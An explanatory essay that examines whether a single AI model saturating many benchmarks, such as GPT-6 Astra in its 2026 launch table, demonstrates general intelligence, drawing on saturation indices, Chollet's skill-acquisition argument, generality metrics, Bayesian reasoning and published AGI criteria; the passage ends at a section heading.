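# Can one AI model saturate many benchmarks without task-specific tuning, and what would that show about generality?

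## The claim and the meaning of its terms

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of a few hundred mathematics problems, with one point for each correct answer. Others cover law, medicine, programming, video games and many other fields. For a long time, the highest score on each benchmark usually came from a specialised system, trained or engineered for that kind of task. Developers now also release general-purpose models, which they train and offer for many kinds of task, and they publish a long table of benchmark scores with each release.

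Some developers and commentators claim, based on such tables, that a single AI system can saturate many benchmarks and beat the best humans on them without being tuned for any one test. Saturating a benchmark roughly means scoring so close to the maximum score that the test no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another.

In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, OpenAI says the model "saturates" three benchmarks. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle environments) and 100% on ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into working attacks). The announcement also lists 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (professional work), so OpenAI did not claim to saturate every benchmark. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still welcomed reporters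 to the "AGI era" at the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly capable as a person.

The claim can be true or false for the same set of scores, depending on what "a single system", "without tuning", "saturate" and "the best humans" mean.

### One system

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. Two runs with the same weights use the same model. But "one system" often means something looser.

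In research on games, "one model" long meant one learning method. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, or Deep Q-Network, and tested it on seven Atari 2600 games. The network receives the last four frames of the screen and estimates how many points will follow each possible move. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate, sometimes makes a random one, and adjusts the network's weights as the real points come in. With the same design and settings for every game, DQN outscored earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. But the network was trained separately for each game, so each game had its own weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) described the goal as having "a single algorithm" learn "each of the games separately". *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that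 a network trained for one game could not play another well.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning program to pass the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual set. The program trains 32 variants of its playing strategy at once, which differ in how much they favour new situations and how far ahead they count rewards. A controller shifts play towards whichever variant earns the most points in the current game. In Skiing, for example, the whole reward comes at the end of the run. An agent that counts rewards very far ahead can beat the human score there, but that setting made an earlier agent unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 makes the adjustment for Skiing itself, without tuning by hand. The same learning method works for all 57 games, but each trained player is specialised for one game.

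In a stricter sense, "one model" means one set of weights. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights that converts text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into a single stream of symbols and predicts the next symbol. It learned 604 tasks this way. On more than 450 of them it scored above 50%, on a scale where 0% is random action and 100% is the performance of a specialised program for that task. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, though the specialised programs that had generated its training data still outplayed it. Gato is one model in this sense, but it is a poor example of doing without task-specific tuning, because its training data covered all 604 tasks and, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes, it needed further training on tasks outside that data.

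In commercial products, "one model" may refer to a system that routes each request to one of several models. Something like this happened in OpenAI's table of scores for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. The 58.1% listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 includes answers from a second model, Claude Opus 5, which OpenAI substituted whenever Anthropic's service refused a question. In an ensemble, several models answer every question and software combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Ten specialized models behind a router could top ten benchmarks even if none of them could top more than one. The difference between such a system and a single model may not matter to a customer, but it is crucial when assessing generality, the breadth of tasks that a system can do or learn.

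Finally, there is the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and how it submits answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the foundation behind that benchmark, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Because the gap is so large, it seems wrong to call the weights alone "the system". The claim is best read as referring to one set of weights in one harness, used for every test in the table.

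### Without task-specific tuning

Task-specific tuning is any adjustment for one test, and it comes in degrees. From most to least, the main ones are:

1. Further training on the benchmark's own data. Many benchmarks come with practice examples in the same format as the test questions, and developers can adjust a model's weights on these (fine-tuning).
2. Training on similar tasks. OpenAI credits Astra's professional skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments". That names no benchmark, but it presumably helps on benchmarks of professional work.
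3. A special harness or prompt. The weights stay as they are, and the developer builds tools or writes instructions with the test in mind.
4. Selection. The developer runs the model several times, or at several settings, and reports the best result.
5. A few worked examples in the prompt, which show the model the form of the task.
6. Nothing at all: the same weights, harness and settings as on every other test, and a plain instruction.

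The order is approximate, because a harness that engineers refine for months against one test can contain more knowledge of that test than a short round of training adds to a model.

Real results are often hard to place on this ladder. OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings changed, and says the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI added a message asking for clean code and few new test files, and says the prompt "was not optimized for the eval". If both statements are right, these changes adjust the model for a kind of work rather than for one benchmark, and a user could make them too. OpenAI also reports its scores as "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model computes before it answers. If the best setting differs between tests, reporting the maximum is a mild form of selection.

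Most of the disagreement is about training on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks. Critics object that a high score then reflects the developer's choice of practice material, and gives little reason to expect the same performance on a task that nobody thought to include. Defenders can reply that people also prepare for exams, and that a model which has practised every kind of work is general in the sense that matters to its users. Both can be right about the same model, because the critics are predicting how it will do on unfamiliar work and the defenders how it will do on familiar work.

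Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, reach the model before or during the test, for example because someone posted them on a website that later became training text. Even in the strictest set-up, this can give the model practice on the test without any deliberate tuning by the developer.

### Saturate

Announcements tend to use "saturate" for any score close to 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach its ceiling, the highest score that systems can reach in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation. For example, five models that all score about 40% have stagnated, and a better method may still separate them. The paper found saturation in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks.

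To measure this they take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅, as fractions, and divide the gap by its estimated random error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* ]

The saturation index is exp(−*R*²). It is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error and near 0 when the gap is large. The paper calls values of 0.9 or more "very high". For the test size *m*, it uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size.

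That choice has large effects. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%, setting *m* = 20 gives an error of about 7.5 percentage points and an index of 0.93, which counts as very high. Setting *m* = 400 gives an error of about 1.7 points and an index of 0.24, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues report that switching between the two conventions hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks, but that only 18.3% of them keep the same label. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated. It also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

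Under this definition, saturation depends on how a group of models scores on a benchmark, so no single model can saturate a benchmark by itself. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2%, so the benchmark still clearly separates the leading models even though Astra has reached its ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models in the table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, which looks much more like saturation.

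The ceiling can be below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. If the key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions, someone who solves every problem correctly scores 96. A system that scores 100 must have given the same four wrong answers as the key, most likely because it had seen the key. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. If ten questions have two equally good answers and the key accepts only one, a perfect solver loses about five points on average. A score of 95% may therefore be the best a test allows, or the system may have failed to solve five points' worth of real problems. Someone has to check the questions to find out which.

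### The best humans

A human baseline is the human score with which developers compare a model. It may come from average people, experts or champions, whose scores can differ enormously. The usual Atari scale puts random play at 0% and a human player at 100%. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) placed the world records for 58 games on that scale and got a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of roughly 200%. On a new scale with the world record at 100%, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. Toromanoff and colleagues call superhuman claims based on the usual baseline misleading. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, whose program Agent57 beat that baseline in 57 games, concede that it may understate what people can do.

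ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. This compares Astra with a typical participant, so it doesn't show how Astra would do against the participants who needed the fewest actions.

"The best humans" is also ambiguous. It could mean the person with the best overall results or the best specialist in each field. No one is the best lawyer, mathematician and programmer at once, so a model could outperform every individual overall and still lose to a specialist on every benchmark. The wording of the claim suggests the second, harder comparison.

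### How the claim became possible

The systems in this history are long out of date, but each removed an obstacle to the claim. In the late 2010s, the standard way to win a language benchmark was to take a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it for each task, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Systems passed non-expert humans on the GLUE benchmark in little over a year, so Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built a harder collection of language tests, described in *SuperGLUE*. Microsoft's DeBERTa model then scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE against 89.8 for the human baseline, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). These scores were averages across the tasks, so DeBERTa did not necessarily beat the baseline on each one. The baseline also did not represent the best human performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's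 NLU?* (2023) explains that for six of the ten tasks it was a majority vote of five crowdworkers.

OpenAI's GPT-3 performed tasks without separate training for each one. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the model's 175 billion weights fixed and put each task into the prompt, as an instruction alone or with worked examples, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was the highest yet for a model answering from memory, including fine-tuned models. GPT-3 did badly on other tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was therefore competitive on many benchmarks with fixed weights, but did not saturate them. Brown and colleagues also checked for contamination and found that it had little effect on most datasets but possibly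 inflated scores on a few.

With GPT-4, the comparison moved to exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model passed a simulated American bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers, and that OpenAI did "no specific training for these exams". *Caveat Lector* (2024) objects that the training data may have included all earlier bar questions, and that OpenAI's documents do not mention a contamination check for this exam. The second objection seems too strong, because the technical report describes rerunning each exam without the questions found in the training data and gives the lower of the two scores. That check may still have missed some close copies.

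The choice of human comparison group weakened the result more. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it was at the 15th percentile of attorneys.

Testers have since moved on to harder benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists GPQA Diamond and the 2025 questions from a well-known American mathematics contest under "legacy evaluations".

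### One table, two verdicts

Suppose a developer publishes the hypothetical scores below for one model, with the same weights throughout. For the "Tailored set-up" column, the developer chose a harness, prompt and effort setting for each test, and for the "Common set-up" column it used a single configuration for all four.

| Test | Ceiling | Tailored set-up | Common set-up | Practising expert | Champion |
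|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law exam | 97 | 96 | 95 | 78 | 94 |
| Competition mathematics | 100 | 99 | 97 | 61 | 98 |
| Puzzle games | 100 | 98 | 63 | 80 | 97 |
| Software repair | 94 | 93 | 88 | 72 | 92 |

Here, "saturate" means to score within two points of the ceiling. If one system means one set of weights, and only further training counts as tuning, then the tailored scores can be used. On those scores, the model is within two points of the ceiling on every test and ahead of every champion, so the claim is true.

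If the claim requires the same configuration on every test, only the common scores count, and the claim is false. The model still outscores the practising experts on average, by about 86 to 73, but it saturates only the law exam. It scores below the champion on the other three tests, and 17 points below the practising experts on puzzle games.

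## What success on many tests would prove about generality

Suppose a model meets the strictest version of the claim by saturating twenty benchmarks and beating the champions on all of them, with the same weights, harness and setting throughout. The scores measure its performance on those twenty tests. Generality also concerns tasks that nobody tested, including some that the developer never thought of, so inferring it from the scores requires a further argument.

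### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The best-known argument against inferring generality from success on many tests is in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, then an engineer at Google and later a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from the efficiency with which it acquires new skills. Benchmarks mostly measure skill, but Chollet identifies intelligence with the efficiency. He argues that skill at a known task can't demonstrate intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by adding training data.

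Chollet uses a lookup table as an example of skill that comes from data. The table stores situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough entries, it can master any video game for which the developer can generate unlimited practice data. But it doesn't help with a different game, so the developer has to fill a new table.

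OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, is a less extreme case. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Chollet notes that when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

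A person's skill at a task is usually good evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that also work for other things. A machine can play as well without using any of those abilities. Chollet therefore rejects the common complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts each time a machine masters something new. On this view, the critics were right to stop expecting chess to require general intelligence in a machine, because that expectation was mistaken.

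Chollet also gives a formal definition. Leaving out several weights, and for a system that reaches some fixed level of skill, it averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much of the solution goes beyond what the training examples reveal. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the information it took in afterwards. Two systems with identical scores can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times more practice. The definition is not much use for rating a commercial model directly, because it measures information by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can compute in general, and it would need a full account of the training data, which developers don't publish.

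A more usable part of the paper distinguishes tasks that are new to a system from tasks that are also new to its developers. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem that was not in its training data, but its engineers had trained it on thousands of similar problems. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation, because the engineers already knew about that kind of problem. Developer-aware generalisation is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers had encountered, and Chollet holds that a test of generality has to measure this.

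Adding more benchmarks does not fix the problem. Collections such as SuperGLUE and the set of Atari games cover many tasks, but developers know them all in advance and can prepare for each. Chollet contrasts this with human intelligence tests, whose designers assume that nobody has practised the questions. A single test written after the model is finished can therefore be better evidence of generality than twenty older ones.

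Chollet judges a machine's generality against the range of human tasks, not against a standard that people fail. A fit person is general in this sense, able to swim, climb and play basketball but not to survive on Venus. Likewise, people are very good at finding short routes on a flat map, but they are worse than one of the simplest computer methods at finding the longest route, and they are nearly helpless at finding routes in four dimensions.

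There are reasonable objections to measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that this efficiency captures the whole everyday notion of intelligence, though it accepts that it is one manifestation. Also, a model that needed a million times more practice than a person but ended up able to do all human work would score terribly on efficiency, yet it would be odd to call it narrow. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the system to perform the task being tested.

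Part of the paper is also dated. It describes the neural networks of 2019 as closely related to lookup tables, but a year later GPT-3 was learning tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The argument about evidence doesn't depend on how good the systems are, though, because a more capable model can still get a particular score through preparation.

### A measure of how ability is distributed

Chollet's efficiency is hard to measure, but the pattern of a system's successes and failures is also informative. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, pointed out that the methods that score best on wide sets of tasks need not be the most general. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a way to separate generality from capability. They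 call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low, so a simple assistant could be very general but not very capable.

The calculation starts with ψ(*h*), the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system solves. Two quantities come from this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*  (capability, the area under the curve)

*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*  (the same area, with harder tasks counting for more)

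Spread and generality are then

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)  and  Γ = 1/*S*.

If a system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, *M* equals Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Failures on easy tasks, paired with successes on hard ones, increase *M* and lower generality.

Take two invented systems and a test with difficulties from 0 to 10, with equally many questions at every level.

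| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, difficulty 0 to 5 | 100% | 60% |
| Solved, difficulty 5 to 10 | 20% | 60% |
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Capability Ψ | 6 | 6 |
| *M* | 12.5 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 20 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |
| Spread *S* | √(40 − 36) = 2 | √(60 − 36) ≈ 4.9 |
| Generality Γ | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A leaderboard would show A and B tied, but a user can rely on A for any easy task, while B fails two easy tasks in five. A model could get B's results by answering every question correctly in three out of five subjects, whatever the difficulty, and none in the other two. The metric detects this specialisation even if nobody has sorted the questions by subject.

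Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found two computer programs that scored very high on capability but were less general than most of the people who took the same test. The test, taken by 48 people and 12 programs, involved continuing series of letters. The two programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet, so they solved some difficult series of that type but missed simple series of other types. In a test of recognising distorted images, humans and macaques got more than 60% right at each of the lowest difficulty levels, but none of the six neural network designs did. In a third test, built from simple learning environments, the programs were more general than humans of similar capability.

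The metric is least informative about the scores in the claim. A model that solves every question in a test has zero spread on it, and therefore infinite generality, whether it reasoned its way to the answers or memorised them. The metric becomes useful again just below a perfect score. If two models both score 95% on the test above, one that misses only the hardest 5% of questions has zero spread, while one that misses only the easiest 5% has a spread of about 3.1 and a generality of about 0.32. Developers' tables of average scores don't show this difference, which matters a lot to anyone deciding what to trust a model with.

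The metric also needs a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale affects the result. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, a kind of decision tree was the most general on one scale, and a different method was the most general on another. A table that runs from law exams to video games has no obvious common scale. Human success rates are one candidate, but tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for machines.

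The experiments measured skills the systems already had, so the metric doesn't show where those skills came from, which was Chollet's question. The same formulas could be applied to tests of learning, though.

### Generality as broad performance

Some researchers think that the question of origins is a distraction. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and ask how broadly and reliably a model performs. On this view generality is the performance itself, and there is no need for a hidden trait that explains it. They define it as the expected score

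*E*(*M*) = 𝔼ₜ∼Q[ *f*(*t*) ],

where *f*(*t*) is model *M*'s score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and *Q* says how likely each task is to come up.

They reject two assumptions that often accompany this idea. The first is that a fixed set of tasks can stand for all the others. They imagine an engineer who builds a robot for handball and badminton, then finds it can't play polo. The second is that a single inner quantity, such as "athletic intelligence", explains success at all three sports. As evidence against intelligence tests for AI, they show that models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks don't track their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This evidence is fairly weak, because voters may reward a pleasant style that has little to do with ability.

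If generality is an average over tasks, it can be estimated by ordinary sampling. Suppose an examiner draws 20 tasks at random from *Q* after the developer has finished the model, and the model succeeds on all 20. The examiner can then be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 14% of the tasks in *Q*. With 100 successes out of 100, the figure is about 3%. The examiner doesn't need a theory of intelligence to conclude this, or any knowledge of how the model works or how much practice it had.

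The calculation fails unless the tasks are drawn at random, and benchmark tasks are far from random. Their makers choose tasks that a computer can score, and developers know most of the tasks in advance. So Dhar and colleagues do not solve Chollet's problem. They and Chollet would both distrust a table of familiar tests, although for Chollet even a perfect random sample would measure only skill.

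Much then depends on what *Q* contains. A developer could in principle train a model on all the work people pay for today. But if *Q* also includes work that will first appear in five years, the model needs something like the ability Chollet describes.

Dhar and colleagues also say that an average alone is not enough, for the reason that systems A and B illustrate, and they add a measure of spread that they credit to the 2021 metric. Their formula is different, though:

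*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*,

where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. This looks like a mistake. On the test with difficulties from 0 to 10, a model that solves everything gets a spread of 9.1, and system B, which solves 60% at every level, gets 7.1. By this formula B is the more general of the two. A model that solves only the easiest 60% also gets the same spread as one that solves only the hardest 60%. The 2021 formula has neither problem. The error doesn't damage the main argument, which needs only the average and a random sample.

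### Why benchmarks attract practice

A benchmark can stop being a fair sample even if its questions never leak. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a reason for this in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, a December 2025 piece that described a general loss of trust in benchmarks. Developers had come to rely that year on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

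A benchmark is, almost by definition, a set of problems whose answers a program can check. Developers can therefore create very similar practice problems, and can have another model write thousands of them. Karpathy thinks that laboratories under competitive pressure inevitably do so. Their models then improve sharply on tasks close to the benchmarks and less on others, so their abilities are uneven. Karpathy writes that "training on the test set is a new art form" and wonders what it would look like to crush every benchmark without reaching AGI.

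If Karpathy is right, contamination checks miss most of the problem, because practice material can be entirely new and still resemble the test.

Karpathy's passage is an experienced practitioner's opinion and contains no measurements. OpenAI's targeted training of Astra for professional work fits his description, but a company that only wanted a better product would do the same. Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's might also teach skills that carry over to other work, which would make the model's abilities less jagged than Karpathy expects. How far skills carry over is an empirical question. Karpathy also says that human intelligence is jagged in its own way, so uneven abilities don't by themselves show that a system lacks generality.

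### How much a saturated table should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem gives a way to put these arguments together. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is general. If it is, the observer expects it to saturate a set of well-known benchmarks with probability 0.9. If it is not, its developer may still have prepared it for each test, and the observer puts the probability of saturation at 0.5. The model then saturates them all. The probability that it is general becomes

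0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 17%.

Now suppose that nobody could have prepared for the tests, so that a model which is not general would saturate them with a probability of only 0.05. The same success now gives

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 67%.

The model's scores are the same on the familiar and unfamiliar tests. The unfamiliar tests are stronger evidence of generality only because a model that is not general would be less likely to get those scores on them. A general model is 1.8 times as likely as a non-general one to get these scores on the familiar tests, and 18 times as likely on the unfamiliar ones.

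| Tests the model saturates | If general | If not | Result from 10% | Result from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.9 | 0.5 | 17% | 64% |
| New, but of a kind the developer could guess | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 75% |
| Impossible to prepare for | 0.9 | 0.05 | 67% | 95% |

These inputs are invented, and the real ones are open to dispute. An optimist who starts at 50% ends up fairly confident even when the tests are well known, so two people can reason correctly from the same scores and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The middle row is probably the realistic one for many "unseen" tests, since a developer who can't see the questions can often guess their type.

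Success on more benchmarks adds little evidence of generality, because a developer with the money and staff to prepare for one benchmark can usually prepare for the others, so the results are not independent. If the ratio of 1.8 applied to a single benchmark and ten benchmarks were independent, ten successes would multiply the odds by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and raise the observer's probability that the model is general from 10% to about 98%. But suppose that after the first success, each further one has a probability of 0.99 if the model is general and 0.95 if it is merely well prepared. The nine further successes then multiply the odds by only about 1.45 beyond the first success's 1.8, and the observer ends at about 22%.

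Failures on familiar tests are more informative than successes. In the first case above, the probability that a model is general falls from 10% to about 2% if it does not saturate the well-known benchmarks. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore closer to a requirement for generality than to proof of it.

### Published criteria for general AI

Several organisations have tried to specify what a general system would have to do. They differ considerably on the two points that matter most here, whether one system must do everything and how much its developer may prepare it.

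The forecasting platform Metaculus opened two questions on this in 2020, and both require "a single unified software system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on a prediction market, lists four conditions:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it.
- It can control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.
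- It averages at least 90% on a well-known set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer per problem.

Metaculus requires the system to be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a question or report on its progress with the car. This is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs that somebody has "cobbled together". It would presumably exclude a simple router over ten specialists, though perhaps not a router that can also discuss what each one is doing. The one-answer rule stops a developer from submitting the best of many attempts, but developers can still train the system for all four tasks.

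The rule for the multiple-choice questions has apparently become weaker. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the wording of March 2026, includes the 90% average but not the minimum for each subject. Without that minimum, which tested for an even spread of ability, a system could make up for a subject it barely knows with near-perfect scores in the others.

The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, requires a system to pass a simpler Turing test and a test of working out what pronouns refer to, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college admissions test), and play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It also restricts preparation more. The training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though it can include other mathematics problems. The system must learn the Atari game within the equivalent of 100 hours of play, a rare example of a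 limit on experience, much as Chollet would want.

In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and general AI in November 2030, with the middle half of the general AI forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. The general AI date has quickly moved earlier, from October 2033 in a late-2025 copy of the original Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). The weakly general AI date has moved later, from February 2027 in a 2025 copy of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020). That question's odd wording may explain some of the delay. It allows only about ten SAT exams in the training data, but developers train models on much of the public internet, which contains far more, so a model could be well past the intended level of ability and still break the rule.

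*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with levels based on how well a system performs across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult on most of these tasks, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. The paper judges what a system can do regardless of the process behind it, so preparation doesn't in itself count against a system. However, a system that could do only what it had prepared for would fail the tasks that require learning new skills.

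*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, uses a standard drawn from psychology that requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities worth 10% each, such as mathematics, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 was strong in knowledge and mathematics but scored zero on storing long-term memories. Adding more knowledge and mathematics benchmarks would not reveal this gap. The paper also tells evaluators to check whether a model was prepared for the test, for example by rewording questions.

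OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" allows for many specialised ones, and the charter sets no limit on tuning. Under this definition, benchmarks matter only as far as they predict performance at real work. Astra's score of 41.4% on professional work is some way short of what an "AGI era" would require.

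| Criterion | What it covers | Must one system do it all? | Limits on preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | Yes | Fewer than ten SAT exams in training; 100 hours of play |
| Metaculus, general | Four tests, including a robot | Yes | One answer per programming problem |
| *Levels of AGI* | Most non-physical tasks | Yes | None, but it must learn new skills |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten mental abilities | Yes | Checks with altered questions |
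| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | No | None |

The choice of definition can move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

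Forecasts also differ because some don't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the annual State of AI Report, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Its publishers grade their predictions every year, but Lee points out that they gave no criteria for grading this one. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, whose definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050. The cost cap would exclude a system that reaches its scores through enormous computation per question, and none of the criteria in the table includes a similar cap.

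### The argument that current AI is already general

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They think the standard used in this debate is too high. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a body or humanlike thinking, because individual people lack some of these and still count as intelligent.

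They set out three tiers of evidence rather than one decisive test. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the leading models had reached the lower two tiers, and noted that very few people ever reach the third. They argued that we judge general intelligence in one another this way, so holding machines to a stricter standard would be unfair.

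Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores, even across many tasks, are not sufficient evidence. They say developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resembles them, and that the resulting models do worse when conditions change only slightly. They cite medical models that kept answering accurately after testers removed key information from the question, which suggests the models were not using it. They also describe a comparison in which language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence.

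The reply is strongest where it describes such tests, because anyone can repeat them on a newer model. Its claims about what AI cannot do, such as long chains of reasoning, date from early 2026 and are much less reliable. Its economic evidence is also weak on this question. It cites a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption or high costs could keep the gains that low even if the models were general.

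The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that the *Nature* comment treats "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. The distinction matters because most published criteria for AGI are stricter than the comment's. A model could have the flexible competence of an ordinary person and still be unable to do most economically valuable work.

The comment's best argument appeals to how we judge people, which is also where Chollet's objection applies most directly. When a student wins an olympiad medal and then passes a bar exam, we infer that the student could learn accounting too, because one person with a few years to study can't have prepared separately for everything. A developer with thousands of staff and a budget of billions can come much closer to doing that. The same results are therefore weaker evidence about a model, unless we can test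 it on problems its developer did not anticipate.

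## How many benchmarks one model saturates in 2026

By early December 2026, no model had saturated every benchmark it took, although the arguments so far assume one that does. The best-known candidate is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released it on 3 September with a table that covers enough benchmarks to count those Astra saturates and those on which it loses.

### GPT-6 Astra's wins and losses

OpenAI compares the models in 34 rows, not counting safety tests. Most rows are single benchmarks, but some are versions or parts of the same benchmark, and two are indexes that average several. Astra has the highest score in 28 rows, ties for the highest in one and trails in five.

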